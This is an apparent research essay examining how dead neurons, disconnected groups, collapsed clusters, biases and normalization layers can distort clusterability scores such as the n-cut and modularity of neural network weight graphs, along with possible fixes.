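The task loss gives a dead neuron's weights no gradient. The gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero, and the gradient for an incoming weight passes through a ReLU whose slope is zero. Only terms that depend directly on the weights can change them. A clusterability regularizer strengthens the edges inside a cluster, and weight decay weakens them.

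The neuron $d_1$ might not stay dead under this pressure. The weight graph omits biases, so the regularizer would raise the incoming weight and leave the bias unchanged, and the neuron would eventually start to fire. A neuron with negative incoming weights is more likely to stay dead, because strengthening its edges makes those weights more negative. After the first hidden layer, such a neuron is dead even without a bias, because its inputs are ReLU outputs and can't be negative. Networks without biases, like the image networks of Golechha and colleagues, can therefore have dead neurons too.

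A dead neuron's weight could grow by up to about 4.7 before pruning in Filan and colleagues' small digit network. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so even a tiny but steady gradient moves the weight by about 0.001 per step. They trained the network for ten passes through the data in batches of 128, which is roughly 4,700 steps.

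The reset after each step could make the growth compound. If a dead neuron has a single incoming weight of $-\sqrt2$, a step of 0.001 can increase its magnitude by 0.07 percent, and the reset then scales up the outgoing weights by the same percentage. Over 4,700 steps, this alone could multiply the outgoing weights by about 28. These are rough upper limits, since the regularizer's gradient weakens as the score improves.

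Weight decay limits the effect of a single dead neuron much more than it limited rescaling. Suppose we use the same strengths as in the rescaling example (0.1 for the regularizer on the second eigenvalue, 0.00005 for weight decay) and vary only the outgoing weights of $d_1$ and $d_2$, keeping their incoming weights at 1. The combined penalty is lowest when the outgoing weights are about 7.5, where the n-cut is 0.32.

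But weight decay penalizes squared weights, so the penalty is smaller when the same padding is spread over many neurons. One dead neuron with a weight of 18 on each side adds 648 to the sum of squared weights, while eighteen dead neurons with a weight of 1 on each side add only 36. Wide networks with many spare neurons are therefore the most susceptible to this padding.

### Dead units in trained networks

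Dead units occur in ordinary training. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracked them in one fully connected layer of image classifiers. Late in training, the share of dead units rose from 19 to 26 percent on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 14 to 24 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 20 to 56 percent on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes).

Those figures overstate the number of neurons that a clusterability score should ignore, because between 51 and 79 percent of the layer's neurons were dead for some classes and alive for others. A neuron that fires only for trucks and buses still does something, and may be the kind of specialist that clusterability researchers hope to find.

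The dead units in that study distorted a different measure of structure, the distance between the network's representations of two classes. A class with more dead units had a larger measured distance from the others, whatever the remaining units did. The distances still grew late in training when they were recomputed using only neurons that were dead for fewer than 20 percent of classes, so dead units were only part of the explanation.

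A similar check would work for clusterability. One could run the data through the network, delete every neuron that never fires, and score what is left. The deletion doesn't change any output on that data, so if the score gets worse, the original score was better only because of neurons that did nothing. In the all-ones example, the deletion restores the n-cut of 1.

A neuron that fires on one image in ten thousand would not be deleted, but it could pad a cluster almost as well as a dead one. We could reduce its influence by multiplying each outgoing weight by the neuron's typical activity. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* uses a similar product, the squared outgoing weight times a measure of the neuron's activation, as a training penalty. This penalty wouldn't limit a dead neuron's outgoing weights, because the product is zero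 however large they get. Using the product as an edge strength would remove a dead neuron's outgoing edges from the graph but leave its incoming edges, so it is still worth deleting fully dead neurons first.

### Small groups cut off from the rest

Neurons that connect only to each other form a cut-off group. No weight leaves the group, so it adds zero to the n-cut, whether it contains half the network or only two neurons joined by a weight of 0.001.

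With twelve clusters, each small cut-off group lowers the n-cut by about 1. If one such group forms its own cluster, it adds nothing to the n-cut, and the algorithm divides the rest of the network into eleven clusters. When the connections are even, the n-cut is then about 10 instead of 11. With eleven such groups, the entire working network can be the twelfth cluster, and the n-cut is zero.

One cut-off group in each network would lower the average n-cut by about as much as Filan and colleagues' regularizer did. Nothing they report suggests that this happened, but one would need more than the n-cut, such as the sizes of the clusters, to distinguish it from a mild improvement throughout the network.

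The regularizer rewards cut-off groups. Each disconnected piece adds a zero eigenvalue, so three small groups are enough to bring all three penalized eigenvalues to zero. In the small network, which has 49 input pixels and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, one such group could consist of a corner pixel and one neuron in the first hidden layer. The corners of handwritten digit images are nearly always blank, so the network would lose almost no information, and it would still have 63 neurons in that layer. Making three such groups requires setting about 520 of the network's roughly 12,000 weights to zero. Each cut-off neuron can still satisfy the incoming-norm constraint by keeping an incoming weight of $\sqrt2$.

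No experiment here directly tests whether gradient descent would find this solution, but near-complete cut-offs have appeared in practice without any clusterability regularizer. When Filan and colleagues trained their larger networks with an L2 penalty, which, like weight decay, penalizes squared weights, they occasionally got n-cuts near zero. They wrote that this "seemed to be due to extremely unbalanced clusterings", in which small groups of neurons had effectively disconnected from the rest. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, reasoning that the original score didn't reflect the clusterability of most of the network.

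They were surely right about the scores. Their remedy is less satisfactory, since it selects networks by the quantity under study. They don't report how many networks they replaced or what threshold they used. The filter also catches only extreme cases, because a network with one or two cut-off groups would have an n-cut of 8 or 9 and pass as normal. Deleting small disconnected pieces from the graph and clustering the rest again would have dealt with both extreme and milder cases without retraining.

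Pruning often removed every weight attached to a neuron. Filan and colleagues dropped such neurons from the graph so that spectral clustering could run, since the normalized Laplacian divides by a neuron's degree, which would be zero. Random deletion can't explain these isolated neurons. A neuron in the middle of their larger networks has 512 connections, and deleting 90 percent of weights at random would remove all of them with a probability below one in $10^{23}$. Pruning must concentrate on particular neurons, so groups with only a few surviving connections are likely too. Two neurons connected only to each other are as useless as an isolated neuron, but they stay in the graph and can form a cluster without cutting any weights. Shuffling the weights can also create cut-off groups, which complicates comparisons with shuffled copies.

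### Why dividing by volume is not enough

The n-cut was meant to avoid tiny clusters. *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (Shi and Malik, 2000) introduced it to divide images into regions, because minimizing the plain cut tends to isolate single nodes. In the paper's example of scattered points, separating one stray point gives a lower cut value than separating the two obvious halves.

Shi and Malik expected division by volume to rule out small sets in general, since the crossing weight will "almost certainly" be a large percentage of a small set's total. This expectation fails when a few nodes are attached mainly to each other. If two neurons share an edge of strength $s$ and have total strength $t$ to everything else, together they contribute

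$$\frac{t}{2s+t}$$

to the n-cut. At $t=s/10$ that is less than 0.05.

Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, show that sparse graphs are full of such groups. They define a dangling set as $g$ nodes joined in a tree by $g-1$ edges, with one further edge to the rest of the graph. Its volume is $2(g-1)+1$, so the share of its edge weight that leaves is

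$$\frac{1}{2g-1}.$$

For six nodes this is 1/11. Suppose the graph also contains two real communities of equal size, and an edge is ten times as likely within a community as between them. About 1/11 of each community's edges lead out, so the n-cut of the correct division is about 2/11. Cutting off a dangling set of only four nodes gives a lower n-cut, 1/7 plus a negligible amount for the rest of the graph.

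Zhang and Rohe prove that in random graphs where a fixed share of nodes has few connections, the expected number of dangling sets grows in proportion to the size of the graph. A graph has at least half as many small eigenvalues as dangling sets. A large sparse graph can therefore have so many small eigenvalues from noise that they hide the ones belonging to real communities.

Their theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks. Unpruned layers are dense, and even after 90 percent pruning, a typical neuron in the larger networks of Filan and colleagues keeps about fifty connections. The danger is probably greatest at the network's periphery, such as around pixels that are always blank. That would fit with near-zero n-cuts appearing only occasionally.

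### A weak edge between every pair

The standard repair is to add a weak edge of strength $\tau/N$ between every pair of nodes before clustering, where $N$ is the number of nodes. *Impact of regularization on Spectral Clustering* (2013) credits the procedure to Amini and colleagues. Zhang and Rohe explain why it works by writing out the new score of a cluster $X$:

$$\frac{W(X,\bar X)+\frac{\tau}{N}|X||\bar X|}{\mathrm{vol}(X)+\tau|X|},$$

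where $|X|$ is the number of nodes in the cluster. The original score of a cut-off group is zero because $W(X,\bar X)$ is zero. The new one is positive because the group now has weak edges to every other node. For a small group whose nodes have an average degree of $\bar d$, it is about $\tau/(\bar d+\tau)$. If the group's own edges are much weaker than $\tau$, the score is near 1, as bad as that of a lone neuron.

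Zhang and Rohe tested this on 37 real networks by hiding half of the edges and clustering the nodes with the other half. Ordinary spectral clustering tended to find groups of hundreds of nodes or fewer, while the smoothed version, with $\tau$ equal to the average degree, found groups of thousands. Some of the small groups had no internal edges in the hidden half, so they were noise in the edges used for clustering. A researcher could try the same test on a neural network by finding clusters with half of the weights and computing the n-cut on the other half.

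The choice of $\tau$ needs some care. *Impact of regularization on Spectral Clustering* uses the limit of very large $\tau$ to explain why performance in earlier experiments stopped changing once $\tau$ passed a certain value. Zhang and Rohe's guarantee holds only if $\tau$ lies between a lower and an upper limit and the small group has less than half the average degree of the real cluster. A cut-off group with large weights doesn't meet the degree condition. If its average degree is ten times $\tau$, its smoothed score is only about 0.09.

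Smoothing doesn't help with padding either. With $\tau$ at the average degree, the smoothed n-cut of two equal halves is half the original n-cut plus 1/2, so the all-ones network scores 1 and two perfectly separate halves score 0.5. The network padded with one dead neuron per cluster at $M=18$ scores 0.55, so it still looks almost perfectly modular.

### When one cluster takes everything

If a method can choose the clusters freely, the easiest way to eliminate weight between clusters is to put every node into one cluster. Spectral clustering doesn't usually do this, because it looks for a fixed number of clusters, but methods that learn the assignment by gradient descent regularly do.

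The best evidence comes from graph pooling, which shrinks a graph by merging groups of nodes. It is used in neural networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules or citation networks. In pooling, the graph is fixed and the network learns which cluster each node belongs to, whereas Golechha and colleagues fix the clusters and train the weights. The failures in pooling still show what happens when an optimizer can satisfy a cut score trivially.

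Let $S$ be a matrix with one row per node, whose entries give the share of the node assigned to each of $k$ clusters. Bianchi, Grattarola and Alippi (2020), in *Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling*, train $S$ to minimize

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top \tilde A S)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top \tilde D S)}+\left\|\frac{S^\top S}{\|S^\top S\|}-\frac{I}{\sqrt k}\right\|,$$

where $\tilde A$ is a normalized version of the edge matrix, $\tilde D$ holds its degrees, $I$ is the identity matrix and the double bars denote the root of the summed squares. Their method is called MinCutPool. The first term rewards edges inside clusters. They point out two degenerate ways to minimize it: assign every node to the same cluster, or assign every node equally to all clusters.

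The second term, the orthogonality penalty, is meant to prevent both degenerate assignments. When each node belongs to a single cluster, $S^\top S$ is a diagonal matrix of cluster sizes, and the penalty is zero if the sizes are equal. The degenerate assignments each receive a penalty of $\sqrt{2-2/\sqrt k}$, which is 1 for four clusters.

Bianchi and colleagues also expected the task to discourage collapse, since a network that merges all nodes loses most of its information. They reported that MinCutPool never gave degenerate solutions in practice.

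Later results conflict with this. In *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, Duval (2022) ran MinCutPool on two networks of products that Amazon customers buy together. All nodes ended up in "less than 10% of clusters", which almost certainly means one cluster, since there were only eight and ten to choose from. Tuning didn't help. The clusters scored 0.09 and 0.03 for agreement with the true product categories, where 1 is perfect.

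Duval attributes the problem to MinCutPool's denominator. A true n-cut divides each cluster's internal weight by that cluster's own volume. MinCutPool adds up the internal weights of all clusters and divides once by the total volume. If each node belongs to exactly one cluster, that total is the same for every possible assignment, so the method minimizes the plain cut, which has the weakness that Shi and Malik set out to remove. The denominator varies for partial assignments, so the argument isn't exact during training. Duval's own method, HoscPool, divides cluster by cluster, and the version that uses ordinary edges scored about 0.50 on both Amazon networks.

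This doesn't remove every degenerate solution. If every node belongs equally to all clusters, each cluster's ratio in HoscPool is 1, so the loss reaches its minimum on any graph. HoscPool has an optional penalty for unbalanced clusters and for nodes spread over several clusters, and Duval found that it often made training smoother.

Task accuracy did little to reveal collapse. When Duval trained pooling methods to classify whole graphs, MinCutPool and a similar method put most nodes into a few clusters. MinCutPool was still about as accurate as pooling nodes at random, with 75.9 against 75.7 percent on a set of proteins and 89.0 against 89.3 percent on a set of online discussions. Similarly, good accuracy after training for clusterability doesn't show that the clusters have useful, separate functions.

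### Penalties for unequal clusters

A penalty strong enough to stop collapse can dominate training. Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, tracked both terms of the MinCutPool loss over 200 passes on Cora, a network of about 2,700 research papers linked by citations. The orthogonality penalty dominated and the cut term became worse than random, so the method produced tidy assignments that had little to do with the graph.

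Their alternative, DMoN (Deep Modularity Networks), maximizes the modularity $Q$ and adds a milder penalty:

$$-\frac{1}{2m}\mathrm{Tr}(S^\top B S)+\frac{\sqrt k}{n}\left\|\sum_i S_i\right\|-1,\qquad B_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{d_id_j}{2m}.$$

$S_i$ is the row for node $i$, $n$ is the number of nodes, and the rows sum to a vector of cluster sizes. For $k$ equal clusters, this vector has Euclidean length $n/\sqrt k$ and the penalty is zero. If one cluster has all the nodes, the length is $n$ and the penalty is $\sqrt k-1$. Tsitsulin and colleagues describe the range as 0 to 1, but that is correct only for four clusters. With 100 clusters, the penalty for complete collapse is 9.

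The penalty depends only on cluster sizes, so it doesn't determine which nodes go together. On Cora, an average of 12 percent of a cluster's edges led out of it with DMoN, compared with 23 percent with MinCutPool.

The strength of a penalty can matter as much as its form. *Neural Normalized Cut* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to assign images to clusters by minimizing a relaxed n-cut plus an orthogonality penalty with an adjustable weight. On MNIST, the assignment collapsed when the weight was below about 80. Results were stable from 80 to 240, and a very large weight made the clusters worse. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the stable range was 80 to 180.

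He and colleagues also suggest how to find the lower threshold without knowing the correct clusters. They first train with a very large weight, around a million, to see how small the penalty term can get. Then they reduce the weight and look for the value at which the cut term is lowest while the penalty term is still at its minimum. Below that value, a cut term near zero is a sign of collapse.

Some other methods use a related penalty that has been criticized for assuming that all clusters are equally large, which is misleading when the real groups differ in size. The same objection applies to dividing a neural network into equal-sized blocks, since recognizing a vertical line presumably takes fewer neurons than telling cats from dogs.

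### Equal clusters with unequal work

When clusters are fixed and equal in size, as in the work of Golechha and colleagues, neurons cannot change cluster, so they cannot all end up assigned to the same one. However, the network's computation can still become concentrated in one cluster.

Suppose each hidden layer has 64 neurons in four blocks of 16, all weights between blocks are zero, and 16 neurons per layer are enough for the task. The first block learns the whole task, and the other three keep some internal weights but contribute nothing to the output. $C$ equals 1 in every matrix between two hidden layers, just as it would if the four blocks did four separate jobs.

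The matrices at the ends of the network are more restrictive. If inputs and outputs are also divided among the blocks, $C$ can equal 1 everywhere only if each output depends only on inputs in its own block, which most tasks don't allow. But $C$ can come close to 1 if the first block receives all the inputs through small weights and the idle blocks have large internal weights, which make up most of the total squared weight. For example, if the working weights alone would give $C=0.25$, and the idle neurons' weights have 29 times the total squared weight, all of it within blocks, the whole matrix has $C=0.975$.

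The regularizer should push networks somewhat towards one dominant cluster. If parts of a task need to exchange information, computing them in different blocks requires weights between blocks, which the regularizer penalizes. Computing them in the same block avoids this penalty. So the more a task resists separation, the more the regularizer favours putting it all in one block, at least while that block has room. This is a theoretical argument, and the strength of the effect in real training depends on how much capacity the task needs.

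Each block could also learn the same complete solution and supply a quarter of the final answer. The hidden matrices would have a $C$ of 1, and a penalty for unequal work wouldn't detect the duplication because all blocks would do equal work. Ablation can expose both idle and duplicate blocks, because switching off an idle block changes nothing and switching off any one of four copies harms all abilities alike, if it does any harm.

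### What Q prevents

$Q$ handles several of these problems without an added penalty. When every node is in one cluster, $Q$ is zero, because the edge weight inside the cluster is exactly what a random graph would have. More generally, if the clusters hold shares $a_1,\dots,a_k$ of the total volume,

$$Q\le 1-\sum_i a_i^2.$$

If one cluster holds 90 percent of the volume, $Q$ can't exceed 0.19. Dividing a network into a completely cut-off group with 1 percent of the volume and everything else gives a $Q$ of only 0.02, but an n-cut of zero, which is the best possible score.

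The protection against a dominant cluster covers only how weight is distributed, not how much of the computation each cluster does. Adding dead neurons to the all-ones network raised $Q$ from 0 to 0.45, close to the two-cluster maximum of 0.5. Four disconnected blocks with equal volumes reach the four-cluster maximum of 0.75 even if three of them are idle. Weight decay would shrink the weights of idle blocks, but training for $Q$ might preserve them because $Q$ is highest when volumes are equal.

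Starting from the formula for $Q$, we can also derive two problems that have nothing to do with dead or idle neurons. One is a resolution limit. Suppose two clusters have volumes $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the edges between them have a total strength of $w$. Merging them raises $Q$ whenever

$$w>\frac{v_1v_2}{2m},$$

where $2m$ is the volume of the entire graph. In a graph with a volume of 10,000, two clusters with a volume of 90 each should be merged if a single edge of strength 1 joins them, although that edge is barely 1 percent of either cluster's volume. Maximizing $Q$ can therefore hide small modules in a large network. Since the threshold depends on the total volume, large useless weights elsewhere in the network can also cause two clusters to merge.

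The other problem is that sparse graphs without communities can have a high $Q$. In a ring of 100 nodes, each joined to its two neighbours, no part differs from any other. But cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes leaves 90 percent of the edges inside clusters, compared with 10 percent expected by chance, so $Q$ is 0.8. A random graph in which every node has two edges is a collection of such rings, so large random graphs of this kind also score far above Newman's threshold of 0.3.

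Dense graphs are much less prone to this. Before training, Filan and colleagues' larger networks had n-cuts that correspond to a $Q$ of only 0.05 to 0.07, assuming their twelve clusters had equal volumes. Pruning can raise a network's $Q$ simply by making it sparser.

A higher $Q$ doesn't reliably mean more meaningful clusters, either. Tsitsulin and colleagues compared several methods on Citeseer, another citation network. The method that maximized $Q$ using only the links reached 0.78, but its clusters' agreement with the papers' topics was 0.15 on a scale up to 1. Clustering on features learned from both the text and the links gave a lower $Q$ of 0.74 but a better agreement of 0.40. They also note that $Q$ is comparable only between graphs with the same degree distribution. Training for clusterability changes the total weight of each neuron's connections, which is its degree in the graph,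 so part of any difference in $Q$ between a regularized network and an ordinary one may come from this change.

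## Influence that passes through biases and normalization layers

The weight graph contains only weights, so it can miss some of the influence between clusters. Biases can make one cluster influence another more than the edges between them suggest, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm let one cluster influence another without any edge between them.

### What a bias can and cannot do

A bias has the same value for every input, so it can't carry information from one cluster to another.

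A bias can determine how much a weak signal affects a neuron's output. For example, a ReLU neuron in cluster B might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The input $u$ comes from cluster B with a weight of 1, and the input $a$ comes from cluster A with a weight of 0.1.

| $u$ | $a$ | Output with a bias of 0 | Output with a bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
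| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

With a bias of 0, the neuron's output depends mostly on $u$. If the two inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1 equally often, $a$ accounts for about 1 percent of the variance in the output. With a bias of −1, the neuron fires only when both inputs are 1, so they matter equally. An outgoing weight of 10 can restore the output to its normal size.

The incoming edges are the same in both cases, and 99 percent of their squared weight comes from inside the cluster. Rescaling the incoming weights doesn't help, because $u$'s edge stays ten times as strong as $a$'s. This example supports the objection that a graph without biases may miss how the network behaves. The influence still travels along an edge of the graph, but the edge looks negligible.

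*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports a constant with a similar role in a small language model trained on Python code. The model has to predict whether a list closes with one bracket or two. One attention head estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. A second head has an attention sink, a learned constant in the denominator of its attention formula. The nesting signal outweighs this constant only in nested lists, so the constant turns a gradual signal into a yes-or-no decision.

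A bias can also replace a nearly constant input from another cluster. If A always sends B a signal close to 5 through a weight of 1, training could delete that weight and add 5 to B's bias. The clusterability score would rightly improve.

This replacement can change ablation results. Setting A's outputs to zero damages B before the replacement but not after it, while freezing them at their average value does almost no damage in either case. Gao and colleagues ablate parts of their models by freezing outputs at their average value, which is the better choice for comparing networks whose constant signals may have moved into biases.

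### One set of weights, seven tasks

In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, froze them and trained only the biases of the hidden neurons. They proved that such a network can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if its hidden layer is wide enough. This works because a large enough collection of random neurons almost certainly contains a group that nearly matches the desired network, and low enough biases can switch off all the others.

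They also trained a network with 32,000 hidden neurons on seven image classification tasks, including handwritten digits, clothing and characters from several scripts. The network used the same random weights for every task, and only the biases differed. Its accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks, and significantly worse only on a set of Japanese characters.

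All seven networks have the same weight graph, so they also have the same n-cut, $Q$ and $C$. But they perform different tasks and use their neurons differently. Some groups of neurons varied strongly on one task and little on the others, while other groups responded to many tasks. A score that ignores biases can't measure these differences. Williams and colleagues caution, however, that a neuron can vary a lot on a task without being useful for it.

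Deleting nearly silent neurons before computing the score would capture part of the biases' effect. In a related experiment with 10,000 hidden neurons, Williams and colleagues kept only the roughly 6,200 whose output varied by more than a small threshold, and accuracy fell by about 1 percent.

Another option is to build the graph from the Jacobian, which records how much each neuron's output changes when another neuron's output changes slightly. Williams and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into each other, to produce a cosine wave by changing only its biases. The eigenvalues of the fixed weight matrix didn't reflect the oscillation, but the Jacobian developed the pairs of large eigenvalues that produce it.

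Averaging the absolute Jacobian over many inputs would give edges that reflect biases and normalization as well as weights, but it would still give the wrong result for the example in the table. When that neuron is active, a small change in $u$ has ten times the effect of the same change in $a$, whatever the bias. Their equal importance shows up only when we switch them fully between 0 and 1, so the influence test needs to swap whole signals.

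### Using a bias to get around the weight reset

To counter ReLU rescaling, Filan and colleagues reset the joint norm of each neuron's incoming weights and bias to a fixed value. Training can get around this constraint by making the bias large, which leaves less of the norm for the weights.

The all-ones network has a best two-way n-cut of 1. If its inputs are never negative, $h_2$ always passes on its signal, so raising the bias of $h_2$ from 0 to $\sqrt{198}$, about 14.1, and lowering the bias of each output by the same amount leaves the outputs unchanged. But the incoming vector of $h_2$ becomes $(1,1,14.1)$, whose length is $10\sqrt2$. The reset divides this vector by 10 and multiplies the outgoing weights of $h_2$ by 10.

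The edges from the inputs to $h_2$ now have strength 0.1, and those from $h_2$ to the outputs have strength 10. All the edges of $h_1$ still have strength 1. If we put the inputs with $h_1$ and the outputs with $h_2$,

$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{2.2}{6.2}+\frac{2.2}{42.2}\approx0.41.$$

Larger biases bring this value closer to 1/3. The network still computes the same function on its data, and it satisfies the constraint.

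A simple fix is to leave the bias out of the length. The incoming weights of $h_2$ then keep a length of $\sqrt2$ however large its bias becomes. Filan and colleagues don't report the biases of their regularized networks, so we can't tell whether training changed the score by enlarging them. Weight decay would discourage this, because the outgoing weights have to grow.

### BatchNorm changes scale but does not mix channels

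BatchNorm normalizes each channel separately. During training it uses the channel's mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. When the trained network is in use, it replaces them with fixed averages collected during training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$, so a channel with input $z$ outputs

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,z+\left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

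The factor $\gamma/\sigma$ is a fixed number, and the term in brackets is an ordinary bias. Neither depends on the other channels' activations, so BatchNorm can't pass information from one cluster to another. But it can make a connection's effective strength differ from its weight. If $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, a weight of 0.05 has the effect of a weight of 5.

Filan and colleagues correct for this when BatchNorm sits between two convolutional layers. Before building the graph, they divide each weight by the channel's moving standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiply it by $\gamma$. This also handles a problem that Kunin and colleagues point out, which is that weights feeding a BatchNorm layer can grow without changing the function. If those weights become ten times larger, so does $\sigma$ once its moving average has caught up, and the adjusted weight stays the same. ReLU rescaling is still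 possible, because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can grow while the next layer's weights shrink. The graph still leaves out the bias term.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the weights of image networks at random values and trained only the few normalization parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The networks performed surprisingly well given this restriction, and training disabled about a third of the random features. Folding would reveal a feature disabled by a $\gamma$ near zero, since its incoming edges would almost vanish, but not one disabled by a large negative $\beta$. Williams and colleagues cite two later papers, both from 2023, on what networks can approximate when only their normalization parameters are trained.

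### How LayerNorm and RMSNorm connect clusters

LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute their statistics from the current input, across all the activations in a layer. RMSNorm divides every activation by their root mean square. Without the learned scales and the small constant that prevents division by zero, its formula is

$$y_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}},$$

where $d$ is the number of activations.

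Suppose a layer has two activations, the first in cluster A and the second in cluster B, and normalization divides both by their root mean square. If they are $(1,1)$, the root mean square is 1, and both stay at 1. If they are $(7,1)$, the root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2}=5$, and they become 1.4 and 0.2. The change in A's activation cuts B's normalized activation to a fifth of its size, though B's activation before normalization is 1 in both cases. This happens even if no weight joins the clusters and every clusterability score is perfect.

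LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so it turns $(1,1)$ into $(0,0)$ and $(7,1)$ into $(1,-1)$. Here too, changing A alone changes B's activation.

A single activation has little effect in a wide layer, but a whole cluster can have a large effect. Suppose four clusters contribute equally to the mean square, and one of them doubles its activations. The mean square rises by 75 percent, and the activations of the other three clusters shrink by 24 percent. If the first cluster's activations grow by only 10 percent, the others shrink by about 2.5 percent. So this kind of influence is substantial only when a cluster's overall size varies a lot between inputs.

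A's influence on B through RMSNorm is also limited to a single number, because RMSNorm multiplies all the activations by the same factor. If B's later layers are ReLU layers without biases, that factor only scales B's output and doesn't change which output is largest. If they have biases, A can also affect whether B's neurons fire by changing the factor. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5 fires when normalization scales B's activation to 1, but not when it scales it to 0.2.

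Normalization repeated over many layers can perform complicated computations. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies networks made only of linear layers and LayerNorm. It proves that, with suitable weights, such a network with three neurons per layer can correctly classify any $m$ examples with any labels, using a number of LayerNorm layers that grows at most in proportion to $m$. Without LayerNorm, the network would reduce to a single linear function. The proof does not show how much trained networks rely on LayerNorm.

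RMSNorm can also hide a change in scale, because its output stays the same when we multiply all its inputs by the same positive number. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to define normalization as the removal of overall magnitude. Consider a network with three weight matrices of equal total absolute weight, no biases, and RMSNorm directly after the second matrix. Dividing the second matrix by 100 doesn't change the function, but it lowers the n-cut from 2/3 to about 0.01 if one cluster contains everything before that matrix and the other contains everything after it.

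Weight decay limits ReLU rescaling, but it favours shrinking the second matrix here because no other weights have to grow. A constraint on the norm of incoming weights would prevent this. Transformers have less freedom to shrink a matrix this way because their normalization layers usually act on the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Shrinking one matrix alone changes its share of that sum.

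### Neurons that act through LayerNorm

Ordinary language models use normalization to transmit influence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in a model's last layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits, the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. In GPT-2 Small, they write almost entirely to a small set of directions in the residual stream that the final weight matrix maps to nearly zero.

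Entropy neurons act through the final LayerNorm. They make the residual stream vector longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The model then becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by freezing each neuron at its average activation and measuring the change in the model's loss, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its scale held fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the effect with the scale held fixed was only a small fraction of the total effect. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

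A weight graph uses the absolute values of weights, so it would show strong paths from an entropy neuron to the logits, even though the positive and negative contributions along those paths nearly cancel. It would also omit LayerNorm, through which the neuron has most of its effect.

The effect extends beyond a few unusual neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examined the common shortcut of treating the LayerNorm scale as fixed when estimating an attention head's direct effect on the logits. The shortcut's average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect in GPT-2 Small, and zero in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

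None of these models had a clusterability regularizer. Training with one would somewhat favor reliance on normalization, because the regularizer penalizes weights between clusters but not influence through LayerNorm. Strengthening a cluster's internal weights can also make its activations larger, and it tends to improve the score. Neither Filan and colleagues nor Golechha and colleagues tested whether this happens.

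A researcher could adapt the method of Stolfo and colleagues by running the influence test twice, first with normalization working normally and then with its scale held fixed. The difference between the two results is the influence that passes through normalization. If that difference were larger in regularized networks than in ordinary ones, the regularizer would be shifting influence out of the graph.

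### Training without biases and normalization

The simplest precaution is to leave these components out. Golechha and colleagues do this in their small models. Their image networks have no biases and no listed normalization layers, and their transformer for modular addition has no LayerNorm. So influence through biases or normalization can't explain why the clusters in their CIFAR-10 network are no more specialized than those in an ordinary network.

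The same isn't true of their language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, and they list no changes to biases or normalization. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that act through LayerNorm in models from all three families. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Golechha and colleagues also applied the training for $C$ only to the input and output matrices of the MLP layers, so attention layers could carry information between clusters too. Pythia's MLP matrices reached a $C$ of 0.97, but clusters could still influence each other a lot through other parts of the model.

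Removing biases doesn't remove thresholds altogether. If an input or a neuron is always active, its outgoing weights can play the same role as biases. The graph would then treat those weights as connections even though they carry no information about the input.

### Removing LayerNorm after training

Large models are hard to train without normalization, so Baroni and colleagues removed it from models that were already trained. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with its average value, which makes the layer linear. Changing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they changed one at a time and fine-tuned between changes. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with 300 to 800 steps of fine-tuning.

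On a filtered set of texts, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparable model with LayerNorm, and further fine-tuning didn't remove this small difference. The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The three strongest confidence neurons (also called entropy neurons) no longer had a measurable effect on the loss.

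The largest model had a more serious problem with unfiltered text, where its average loss rose from 2.4 to 130. The median barely changed, which suggests that the model was extremely overconfident on a few unusual passages. Anyone who removes LayerNorm before measuring clusterability should therefore check rare inputs as well as average loss.

Removing LayerNorm before training for clusterability would be safer, because the network then can't satisfy the regularizer by passing influence between clusters through the normalization. Fine-tuning to remove LayerNorm afterwards could rebuild connections between clusters unless the regularizer stays on.

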